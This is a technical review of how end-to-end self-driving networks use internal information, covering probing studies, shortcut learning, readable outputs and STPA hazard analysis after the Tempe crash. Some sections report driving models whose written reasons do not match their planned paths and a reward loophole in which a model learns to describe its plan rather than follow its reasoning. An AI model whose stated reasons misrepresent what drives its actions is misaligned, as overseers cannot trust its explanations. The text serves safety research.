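A probe shows that information is readable, but the network need not use it. To test for use, Jeon and colleagues carried out interventions, deliberate changes to a network's internal activity. An early layer represents each nearby vehicle as a list of 128 numbers. The probe had already identified which direction of change in those numbers corresponds to which future square, so the researchers could shift a vehicle's predicted position:

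new numbers = old numbers + strength × average direction for the chosen squares

They left everything else unchanged, ran the rest of the network and used a second probe to read the car's plan from a later layer. In some scenes they altered another vehicle's predicted path, for example by making it cross the car's path, to see whether the plan would adapt. In others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one.

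| Network | Plan changed after an altered prediction | Plan changed after a corrected prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

In about six cases out of ten, the plan responded to what an earlier layer had encoded about another vehicle, which is the kind of internal interaction the critics describe. The networks contain something that works like a message from prediction to planning, although no engineer specified its content or meaning. An error in that message can spoil the plan. In one example, a random prediction turned a sensible path into a zigzag.

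The behaviour-cloning network changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases where it should have, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 where it should have. In one failure, the researchers moved several vehicles out of the way, but the car's planned position stayed in the same square. A modular planner that ignored part of its object list like this would have a recognisable fault.

However, the coarse grid may exaggerate the failures. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to fall 12.5 metres behind its original plan (½ × 4 × 2.5² = 12.5). A milder response could leave the plan in the same square and count as no change.

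Even for the successes, it is unclear how many plans would have changed after any disturbance of the same size, because the researchers show the effects of random changes in a few examples but don't report how often those changes altered the plan. They also decode the new plans from inside the network without testing them by driving. A new plan that looks safer on the grid might still lead to a collision, or the final steering command might differ from the decoded plan.

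### How far the results resemble Tempe

In Tempe, the software recognised a conflict 1.2 seconds before impact, although its radar had detected Herzberg more than four seconds earlier. The simulated collisions look similar, in that the networks had data about the other vehicles before impact, but a clear signal near the car appeared only in the last second. In both cases, having an object among the inputs did not ensure that the system responded to it in time.

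Jeon and colleagues' networks resemble Uber's software only in reacting late. Uber's software repeatedly mislabelled Herzberg and discarded her tracking history. The networks received vehicle data directly and didn't have to detect anything, so mistaken labels can't explain their lateness. The reinforcement-learning network uses only a single time step, so it has no history to discard. None of the networks had a rule like Uber's that withheld braking for a second.

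The NTSB reconstructed one real crash, while the simulated pattern is an average over many collisions by networks with fewer than 1.5 million parameters. The behaviour-cloning network trained on the full training set had a vehicle-collision rate of 7.3 percent in simulation, which would be intolerable on a road. If a probe detects information only late, the planner may still have used it earlier in a form that a simple probe can't read. The intervention scenes came from the general test set, so they don't show whether an earlier correct prediction would have prevented the collisions.

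### Shortcuts in camera-based models

Researchers have found other unwanted dependences in models that start from camera images. Early evidence came in 2024 from *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, where Li, Yu and colleagues built a small network that received no images, only the car's own speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". On the nuScenes recordings, its planned paths strayed 0.35 metres on average from the human driver's. UniAD and VAD, a similar model from the same year as UniAD, strayed 0.46 and 0.37 metres when their planners also received the car's own motion.

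The main reason was that the car drove straight ahead in 74 percent of the recordings, where carrying on as before is usually right. But Li and colleagues also found that VAD relied heavily on the car's speed. With blank camera images, VAD's object and map detection failed completely, yet its average planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the images and set the reported speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres.

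Blanking the camera images raised the share of planned paths that crossed the road's edge from 2.5 to 3.7 percent, an effect the usual score did not capture. Still, a model with no working perception could come close to passing the standard test of the time. Joint training had reduced the average driving error partly by making the model depend more on speed and less on the cameras.

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated the inputs of UniAD's internal modules as points where small disturbances can affect the final plan, and trained models to withstand them.

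Later work found that networks still relied on speed, and it suggested how other shortcuts could arise. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced how information flows through VAD and identified three places where causal confusion can arise. One is object recognition, where the network may use a pushchair to recognise a pedestrian because the two often appear together. Another is motion prediction, where objects and road features come from the same underlying image features, so the network can't easily tell which of them another car is reacting to.

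If other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down for junctions rather than for braking cars. It would then slow at empty junctions and react too slowly when a car brakes elsewhere. This resembles a mismatched assumption at an interface, because the network correctly represents the car ahead but the planner gives that information too little weight. In training, the road layout was usually enough to tell it when to slow down.

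To weaken such dependences, Tang and colleagues grouped VAD's internal representations into typical contexts and added components that subtract what the context alone could predict. They then trained the whole model from scratch with the original training objective. The table compares their model with the small version of VAD it was based on.

| Test | VAD (small) | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human path | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
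| Same, driving straight | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| Same, turning | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Collision rate on recordings | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Average distance with own speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Bench2Drive driving score (closed loop) | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed successfully | 14.2% | 19.4% |

The smaller gap between turning and driving straight suggests that the changes reduced the model's bias towards going straight. In the speed test, CausalVAD's error is smaller than VAD's, but a false speed reading multiplies it about ninefold, almost exactly as in VAD, so the model still depends heavily on its own speed. The main experiments also don't test the junction shortcut directly, for instance by comparing empty junctions with busy ones, so reduced reliance on that shortcut is a plausible but unproved explanation for the gains.

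The improvement came from a change to the network's structure, while the training objective stayed the same. This matters for the removal argument because training VAD jointly on its planning and perception errors had not removed these dependences.

### Auditing one object at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tries to find shortcuts in a trained model without retraining it. The method deletes one object's representation, runs the planner again and measures how much the plan changes. A formula based on the object's position, speed, class and detection confidence estimates whether the object could physically affect the car. If the plan changes a lot but the formula estimates that the object couldn't affect the car, the method counts the object's influence as spurious.

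Researchers first tried the method on an artificial planner that they had programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. The method found these planted shortcuts with an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for a method that measured only how much each object influenced the plan. Without the formula, an auditor can't distinguish a dangerous reliance on mailboxes from a sensible reliance on the car in front.

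They then audited SparseDrive, a modular end-to-end model that plans from six cameras, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 object representations. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, or nearly 5 percent. Deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, so relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting the average relevant one.

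That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame contained about 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small effects will always exceed their mean. If the influence of irrelevant objects followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average about 0.02. The measured value is more than twice that, so some irrelevant objects probably do have unusually large influence, though by a smaller margin than the comparison suggests.

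It is unclear whether relying on the suspicious objects makes the driving worse. When Guo and colleagues suppressed these objects, the average distance from the human path rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from zero to 0.08 percent. They take the small change as a sign that the distance measure can't detect spurious reliance, which agrees with Li and colleagues' findings. The small change could also mean that the reliance is harmless or even useful. The formula gives almost no weight to a parked car outside the lane, but a careful driver on a narrow street slows down beside parked cars. Only closed-loop driving could settle this, and the researchers leave it to future work.

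The audit covers only objects that the model has detected, and it can miss a shortcut spread thinly over many of them. The researchers also cleared the planner's memory before each frame to keep the results reproducible, so they could not have found a fault like the track reset.

### Which reading the evidence supports

The researchers in these studies did not look for a learned version of Uber's track reset, and they found nothing that closely resembles one. The thought experiment shows that an old failure can persist inside a network, but there is little evidence that ordinary joint training preserves it.

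The evidence best supports the view that the function of prediction remains but fails in new ways. The interventions show that planning still depends on something like prediction in networks without a prediction module. The other results show failures that Uber's rules would not have suggested, such as driving worse on an empty road or planning almost normally with blank cameras. An engineer who tested a new network only for the known faults of a modular stack would probably miss both. How often such failures cause crashes in commercial cars is unknown, because all these networks are research models and several of the tests never executed the plans.

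The most relevant figures for the claim that failures become rarer but harder to locate come from Jeon and colleagues' reinforcement-learning network. As its training grew from 1,000 to 10,000 scenes, its vehicle-collision rate fell from 6.0 to 2.3 percent, and the probe's advantage over raw inputs at four seconds fell from 0.068 to slightly below zero. The network's internal activity became less informative about where other vehicles would be as its driving improved. In the behaviour-cloning network, collisions fell and predictions became more readable up to 10,000 scenes, so better driving doesn't always make a network less readable.

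Interactions inside a trained network can sometimes be located. CADET traced influence to individual objects, which was possible because SparseDrive keeps a separate representation for each one. A monolithic network might have no separate representations to delete, so researchers would first have to find the relevant directions in its activity, as Jeon and colleagues did with probes. Even a successful audit identifies a dependence only in the scenes it examined, whereas engineers who read Uber's reset rule could predict what would happen to every relabelled object on every road.

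## Whether readable intermediate outputs show what the planner uses

Finding hidden dependencies after training is slow, so some developers train a model to produce readable outputs alongside its driving plan. These may include a list of objects, a map or a sentence giving the reason for a manoeuvre. Joint training still determines what the model's parts pass to each other, and engineers get something they can check. But a readable output explains the driving only if the planner uses it.

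### The Waymo Foundation Model

Waymo presents its Foundation Model as an improvement on both pure end-to-end and modular designs. In this model, a sensor-fusion encoder and a vision-language model feed the World Decoder. The encoder produces objects and semantic labels as well as embeddings. The vision-language model helps where geometry alone isn't enough. For example, if a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it are clear, the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The World Decoder produces a map as well as the car's trajectory. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one with a similar structure to imitate it.

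The company gives three uses for the readable objects, attributes and road elements. They let software check that the car's decisions are correct and safe while it drives. They give the simulator a compact description of a scene, from which it can generate realistic camera and lidar data. They also provide feedback for evaluating driving and for rewarding good driving in training.

None of these uses requires the planner to have relied on the objects, and Waymo doesn't claim that the objects explain the car's choices. Waymo calls the embeddings the "rich interface between model components" and the structured results "additional", which suggests that the World Decoder works mainly from embeddings. The decoder may also take the object list as input, but this is unclear from the published description.

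### On the path or beside it

An output lies on the path to the plan if the planner receives it, and beside the path if the model computes the output and the plan separately from the same internal features. In the earlier notation, f turns sensor data x into features z, and g produces the action a. If h is the function that turns the features into a readable output o, there are three possible arrangements:

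- beside the path: o = h(z) and a = g(z)
- on the path, as the planner's only source: o = h(z) and a = g(o)
- on the path, as one source among several: o = h(z) and a = g(z, o)

The modular stack uses the second arrangement, since its planner knows nothing about a pedestrian except what the object record contains.

With an output beside the path, the object list can be right while the plan is wrong. Suppose the features include a number p, which is 1 when a person is on the road ahead, and a number s, which is 1 when there are crosswalk stripes. The object list reports a pedestrian whenever p is 1. In the training data everyone crosses at crosswalks, so p and s always rise together, and the planner happens to learn this rule:

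braking = 0.2 × p + 3.8 × s (in m/s²)

At a crosswalk, the car brakes at 4 m/s² for a pedestrian. In the middle of a block, p is 1 and s is 0, so the list correctly reports a pedestrian, but the car brakes at only 0.2 m/s², which a passenger would barely notice. More training on labelled objects could make the list perfect without correcting the planner's rule.

An object's absence from the intermediate output also does not show whether the planner ignored it. UniAD's planner may have responded to the two vehicles that its tracker missed, because the planner also read the features directly.

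### PARA-Drive: outputs that engineers can switch off

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues built a model whose planner uses none of its readable outputs. They started from UniAD and cut the connections between its modules. The planner takes in only the overhead grid of features, a command such as "turn left" and, in one version, the car's own motion. The mapping, motion and occupancy modules use the same grid in parallel. Engineers can switch these modules off while the car is driving without changing the plan. With them off, the model ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

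A display of the pedestrians such a model detects would therefore show nothing directly about its plan. But the modules did matter during training. Weng and colleagues trained planners with one module left out at a time and tested them on nuScenes recordings.

| Modules trained with the planner | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% |
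| All except mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% |
| All except occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% |
| All except motion | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% |

Learning to predict motion and occupancy apparently put information that the planner needed into the shared grid. So a correct object list is good evidence that the information is available to the planner, but not that the planner uses it in a particular scene.

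The researchers also removed the planner's access to the grid and gave it only the motion module's results. The planner's collision rate was 0.14 percent when it received the module's learned queries and 0.97 percent, about seven times as high, when it received readable boxes. Engineers can be sure that a readable output contains all the information the planner uses only if the planner has no other source. In this test, restricting the planner to readable boxes lost a lot of useful information. These were open-loop tests, so the size of the loss in real driving is unknown.

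### What a list beside the path can still do

A list of detected objects output alongside the planned path can still help prevent a crash. If the list contains a pedestrian and the path passes through her position, a validation layer can reject the plan without knowing how the planner produced it. This check depends on the list being correct, and it can fail if the features shared by the list and the planner do not capture the pedestrian, because both outputs may then omit her.

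The list can also narrow the search after a crash. If the pedestrian was on it, investigators know that the sensors and the early part of the network detected her, and can concentrate on what happened afterwards. But they can't conclude that the planner took her into account and treated the gap as safe. Similarly, a company's report of how many pedestrians its model detects doesn't show how many the car will brake for.

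### Models that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action models produce text about the scene as well as a driving plan. Many first output a reason, such as the need to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then a trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes such models as more interpretable than networks that go straight from images to actions.

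The written reason, like an object list, may or may not be an input to the planner. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models derive the text and the trajectory from shared visual features, in which case the text may only explain the action after the fact. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models that generates the trajectory has access to the written reason, the camera images and the car's recent motion. It could rely on any of these, so researchers have to test which ones affect the trajectory.

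Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several versions of one model on about 50,000 scenes, giving each version different information. The version that wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving, compared with 92.6 for a version without reasoning and 92.5 for a version with neither reasoning nor camera images. When the researchers kept the images and the reasoning but withheld the car's speed, past positions and route, the score fell to 79.2.

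They also replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for going one way and planned to go the other.

The scores are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model without cameras can score 92.5, most of the test scenes don't require vision, so they can't show whether reasoning helps when vision is needed. The mirrored histories are more convincing because the text and the plan directly contradict each other.

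### Editing the reason and watching the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four finished models and measured how far the planned path moved. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase from the results of the two text edits. The table gives the average movement in metres.

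| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Giving ORION a different instruction had no more effect than rewording the original one. Removing AutoVLA's text had more effect than changing the text's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to meaning, but changing the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

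On average, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's written reasons changed its planned path barely more than paraphrasing them did. But a false reason could still push the model off course. This is awkward for safety, because the text adds a possible source of error while contributing little to the ordinary plan.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed an obstacle in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator and kept replacing its reasoning with text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own reasoning left in place, the car always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Written reasoning that influences the plan is an interface, and a false message passed through it can cause a crash, as in a modular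 stack.

ORION's text also affected its planned path in this study, but the effect did not depend on what the text meant. On an empty road, text that had originally accompanied braking shortened the distance planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

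Yet ORION's text matched its driving more closely than Alpamayo-1.5's did. ORION's stated intention matched its speed changes along 74 to 100 percent of the road, depending on the situation. Alpamayo-1.5's matched along only 13 percent of the stretch between 10 and 20 metres from a blocking car, mainly because the vehicle had already slowed to a crawl while the stated intention was still to slow down. Text and driving can agree because both follow from the same images, so agreement is a poor measure of whether the text affects the driving.

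AutoVLA shows the same pattern. Manalu and colleagues found that its path went to the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases, but inserting a decision from another scene moved the path only 1 centimetre more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 went to the stated side in 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. This result may be partly an artefact, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that moves slightly left within a lane that bends right will end up on the right.

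### Why the Alpamayo results differ

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. They gave the model several reasons that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its trajectory didn't change, but they tried this on only one scene.

The three studies are compatible if the planner relies more on the text when the images are less useful. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator that looks different from the real roads in its training data, so they treat the effects they measured as upper bounds. Manalu and colleagues used recordings of real roads and found that the text had a smaller influence relative to the cameras. A single scene with a clear view might show no influence from the text. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the visibility of an obstacle alone.

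Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models which objects affect the car, and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the share of correct answers and the size of the trajectory error. This suggests that the models that explain better are not generally the ones that drive better. It doesn't show whether any one model uses its own explanation.

A change in the explanation may still be a useful alarm even if the text doesn't control the path, as long as the two tend to go wrong together. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways across 1,996 recordings. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the written reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A severe disturbance can alter the reason and the path separately, so the result doesn't show that the text controls the path.

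### Training reasons and actions to agree

Developers have started to reward models for consistency. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with rewards for sound reasoning, for agreement between reasoning and action, and for a good trajectory. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, rewards a model when the manoeuvre it declares matches the curvature of its path.

A model can earn such rewards either by basing the path on the text, as intended, or by planning as before and learning to describe the plan better. The text and the path agree in both cases, so a monitor that compares them on the road, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes, can catch contradictions but can't tell the two cases apart.

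The released versions of Alpamayo give some idea of what this training achieves. The R1 version that researchers tested had not gone through reinforcement learning, while version 1.5 had. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected version 1.5 three to five times as much as R1, which suggests that the training strengthened the link. But they also report that version 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues say the two differ only in the final stage of training. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

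Song and colleagues found that reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between the text and the plan in their own model. This is less surprising given that they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right format, none of which requires the plan to follow the text.

A reward could instead depend on how the plan changes when someone alters the reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compares several methods, including one of this kind, on about 100,000 driving scenes. The paper's own method uses a trained critic, Pinocchio, to score how faithful the reasoning is. Rewarding the response to altered reasoning seems to address the loophole more directly, since a model can't earn that reward just by describing its plan well. But it would also make the plan more sensitive to false text, as in the simulated pedestrian crashes.

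### Attribution as a warning of planning errors

Engineers can also ignore the model's own account and measure which parts of the images affect its plan. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, did this for three end-to-end planners: UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD. They divided the six camera images into small regions and searched for a set S of regions that scores highly on a weighted version of this sum:

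score = (change in the plan when S is removed) − (change in the plan when only S is kept)

A high score means the plan depends on S and needs little else. The method measures an actual effect on the plan because it reruns the planner on altered images.

The researchers then measured how concentrated this reliance was across all the images, within each camera's view, and between cameras. They expected plans that depended on very little of the scene to be riskier. In about 77 percent of comparisons on nuScenes recordings, the three measures combined ranked a plan that would have hit something as riskier than one that wouldn't have. Chance would give 50 percent. Measures based on the number and location of objects in view reached only 55 to 64 percent. The result held for scenes the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

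The warning was less useful for finding the worst individual plans. When Yang and colleagues flagged the riskiest tenth of plans, they caught about 40 percent of those with the largest errors. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but about 60 percent of the flags were false alarms. The calculation also took about three minutes per scene for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD, which is too slow to use in a moving car.

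Relying heavily on a small part of the input isn't always a fault, either. A car that brakes for a child stepping out between parked vans should depend heavily on one small part of one image. The measures don't identify what is in the important region, so they can't distinguish this case from one where the plan depends on an advertising sign.

### Checks that would show an output is used

The most direct check is to change an output and see whether the plan changes accordingly. If the planner never receives that output, editing it can't affect the plan, so engineers have to change the images or the shared features instead.

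| Output | What to change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Object list on the path | Move or delete one object in the list | Return the list to the planner unedited |
| Written reason on the path | Reverse the decision | Reword it without changing its meaning |
| Any output beside the path | Remove the object from the images | Remove an object of similar size that shouldn't matter |
| Any output beside the path | Shift the shared features until the output changes | Shift them by the same amount in a random direction |

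The last row is close to what Jeon and colleagues did with probes and interventions. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) illustrates why the comparisons are essential. When researchers hid objects from vision-language models, the models changed their decisions about equally whether or not the objects were relevant, while people changed theirs only for the relevant ones. Without the irrelevant objects as a comparison, the models would have appeared to respond sensibly.

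To show what the planner uses, the output also has to change together with the plan. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects from camera images, the models' written reasons no longer included those objects. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's written reason changed from moving right to moving left, but its planned path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

Engineers should measure the size of the response as well. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs to brake at about 3.2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If adding her to the scene produces only 0.2 m/s² of braking, the plan has changed, but the car will still hit her.

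Changing the surroundings separately from the object also helps. In the crosswalk-stripe example, removing the pedestrian lowers the braking only from 4 to 3.8 m/s², so the car brakes hard for an empty crosswalk. Removing the stripes but keeping the pedestrian lowers it to 0.2 m/s². The object list is correct in both tests, so only the plan shows that the car is braking for the stripes.

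## Hazard analysis that treats the network as a single controller

A readable output may not show what a driving network used to make its plan. Safety engineers can avoid this problem by treating the whole network as one controller and leaving its internals out of their analysis. They specify how it must and must not use the brakes, then test whether it complies. STPA suits this approach because analysts start from the harm they want to prevent and work back towards the software.

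### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps, beginning with losses and hazards. For a car that may meet pedestrians, the main loss is death or injury, and two hazards are enough for an example:

- H1: the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian
- H2: the car does not keep a safe distance from another vehicle

Analysts turn each hazard around to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians".

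Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a process model, its internal picture of what it controls, and a control algorithm, which turns that picture into commands. The diagram shows functions and leaves out wiring and code, so analysts can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws all the driving software in a car running Baidu's Apollo 2.0 as a single box, although Apollo is a modular stack.

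The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that is unsafe in the situation, give one at the wrong time, or apply one for too long or too briefly. Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete". The description of each unsafe action must include the context, because whether braking is safe depends on the situation.

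Finally, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why the controller might act unsafely or why a correct command might have no effect. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller doesn't brake after landing because its process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has already stopped. This happens because the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. Engineers then know to test the controller with a brief reading of zero and to change how it decides that the aircraft has stopped.

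### Braking for a person pushing a bicycle

Suppose a monolithic network drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a road with two lanes in its direction. Its feedback is camera images and the car's speed. A woman pushing a bicycle is crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. She becomes visible when the car is 80 metres away, and her pace will put her in front of it four seconds later. For simplicity, the car can brake but not steer around her.

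If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose it should stop 5 metres short of her, and its brakes take a quarter of a second to respond. The network can then wait no longer than

(80 − 40 − 5) ÷ 20 − 0.25 = 1.5 seconds

The table gives one unsafe control action of each type, with the constraint that follows from it and a way to test it. The limits are illustrative.

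| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The network does not brake while she is walking into the car's path (H1) | It must brake whenever she is on course to enter the path | Share of runs without braking, which must be zero |
| Given | The network brakes hard after she has left the path and is walking away, with another car close behind (H2) | It must not brake harder than 2 m/s² in this situation | Highest deceleration in each run |
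| Too late | The network starts braking more than 1.5 seconds after she becomes visible (H1) | It must start within 1.5 seconds | Time from first visibility to the brake command |
| Stopped too soon | The network releases the brakes while she is still in the path (H1) | It must keep braking, or stay stopped, until she has left the path | Time from her leaving the path to the release, which must never be negative |

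The second row matters because a network could satisfy the other three by braking for everyone near the road. False alarms of that kind led Uber to delay emergency braking. A full analysis would have more rows, such as one for braking too weakly, which Leveson and Thomas count as a separate way that giving a command can be unsafe.

The limits also depend on speed. At 50 km/h, the same calculation allows a delay of 3.8 seconds. A network that always takes 2.5 seconds would pass the timing test on a city street and fail it on this road, so the context has to include the car's speed.

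The context in each entry describes the true situation ("a person is crossing"), not what the network has recognised, as Leveson and Thomas insist it must. A controller's error about that situation, such as classifying the person as a vehicle, belongs in the fourth step as a possible cause. The same table therefore applies to Uber's 2018 software, to a modular end-to-end model and to a monolithic one.

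The table also gives a trained network written requirements, which it otherwise lacks. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from a US scientific advisory body, a learned component has no written functional specification, only a set of training examples. That set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. A network that ignores the woman with the bicycle breaks at least one requirement in the table, but without the table it might break no written requirement at all.

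### A test that could expose a track reset

To measure the delay, engineers need to know when the woman first became visible. In a simulator, they can calculate when the camera first has a clear, lit view of her. They shouldn't take this time from the network's own object list, because the measurement would then start only once the network had detected her.

They can then keep her path and pace the same while changing her appearance during the approach. She might step from shadow into lamplight, or turn the bicycle so the camera sees it end-on. Suppose two networks each need 0.8 seconds of her movement before they brake, but one starts over whenever her appearance changes suddenly, while the other keeps the evidence it has already accumulated.

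| Her appearance changes | Delay if the network starts over | Delay if it keeps the history |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| After 0.2 s | 1.0 s | 0.8 s |
| After 0.6 s | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |
| After 0.6 s and 1.2 s | 2.0 s | 0.8 s |

In the network that starts over, each second the engineers postpone the change adds a second to the delay. They would see this pattern without knowing anything about the network's memory. Only the last run exceeds the 1.5-second limit, so engineers who record only passes and failures could miss the trend in the other runs. Even the last run might not end in a collision, because the car would have 35 metres left once its brakes responded and could stop within that distance, with no margin, by braking at 5.7 m/s².

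The coat has to change color during a run, because both networks brake after 0.8 seconds every time if engineers test a red coat and a blue coat in separate runs. They also need a comparison run in which something else of similar size, such as a poster beside the road, changes at the same moment. If that delays braking just as much, the network is reacting to any sudden change in the image. Engineers can also change the coat after 0.8 seconds, when the car is already braking, to see whether it releases the brakes.

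Uber's 2018 software would have failed the timing test badly because it took four seconds after lidar first detected Elaine Herzberg to recognise an emergency.

The test doesn't identify the cause of these delays. A network could produce them by overwriting its record of the woman's movement or by treating the changed figure as a second person. A hand-written tracker outside the network could also produce them by deleting her track. In each case the car brakes too late, which is enough evidence for the engineers to keep it off the road.

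### Where the explanation stops

Analysts who treat the network as a single box can still do much of the fourth step, because many causes of unsafe braking lie outside the network. The table sorts the causes that Leveson and Thomas list by whether analysts can still explain them.

| Possible cause | Example | Can analysts explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Controller hardware fails | The computer loses power | Yes |
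| Another controller sends an unsafe command | A passenger tells the car to speed up | Yes |
| Feedback is wrong, late or missing | Dirt covers the lens | Yes |
| Controller misreads or ignores correct feedback | The images show her, but the network does not respond | No |
| Control algorithm is flawed | The network registers her but brakes too late | No |
| A correct command has no effect | The brakes receive the command but do not engage | Yes |

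The two exceptions matter most here. For Uber's software, an analyst could write a complete scenario in which a change of label erases the pedestrian's past positions, so the car's process model shows a stationary object and the car brakes too late. But for the monolithic network, the analyst can write only that the images showed her clearly and the network did not respond.

Analysts can't tell from outside whether a network has no internal sign that a pedestrian is crossing, or represents her crossing correctly but gives it too little weight. In the Tempe crash, the track reset was a fault of the first kind and the one-second braking delay was a fault of the second, and Uber had to fix them separately.

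Analysts can apply STPA's terms to learned controllers, but they can't determine from those terms what a controller's process model contains at the moment the car fails to brake. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines an AI controller's process model as its understanding, acquired in training, of how the controlled process works. This definition covers only where the process model came from.

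The National Academies go further and say that, as of the end of 2024, it was impossible to inspect the inside of a large network for errors or gaps in its coverage. Researchers have since used probes and interventions to identify parts of what small driving networks represent, but they have not found a rule as general as Uber's track reset.

### What the missing explanation costs

The idea for the appearance test above came from knowing about the Tempe crash. Nothing in the entry "the network starts braking too late while a person is crossing" would lead an analyst to change the person's appearance halfway through a run. In a modular stack, an analyst who reads the reset rule can work out that the dangerous scenes are those where a label changes shortly before the car needs to brake. A dozen well-chosen runs might confirm this.

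Without the rule, engineers have to vary everything that might matter. Ten features of the scene, such as clothing, weather and what she is carrying, give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations if each has four versions, even before counting changes during a run. A large company can simulate a million runs, but only with features that its engineers thought to list. To widen the search, the National Academies recommend altering backgrounds and other inputs that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the output changes. Engineers can do this without a theory of what is wrong, though they still choose what to alter.

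Repairs also become less certain, because developers have to retrain the network instead of changing a rule. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the results of training would be hard to understand even with better access to the network, because training involves feedback and its outcome is sensitive to the network's starting values and to the data. If so, developers have to test the retrained network to find out whether the repair fixed the fault and what else it changed.

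A retrained network might learn to cope with lamplight and a turned bicycle but still start over when the woman opens an umbrella. Developers who don't know the cause can't tell whether they have removed it or only fixed the examples they tested. To reduce this risk, the National Academies want a separate team to decide what test data to collect. They also say research still has to improve the ability to trace an error back to the training data.

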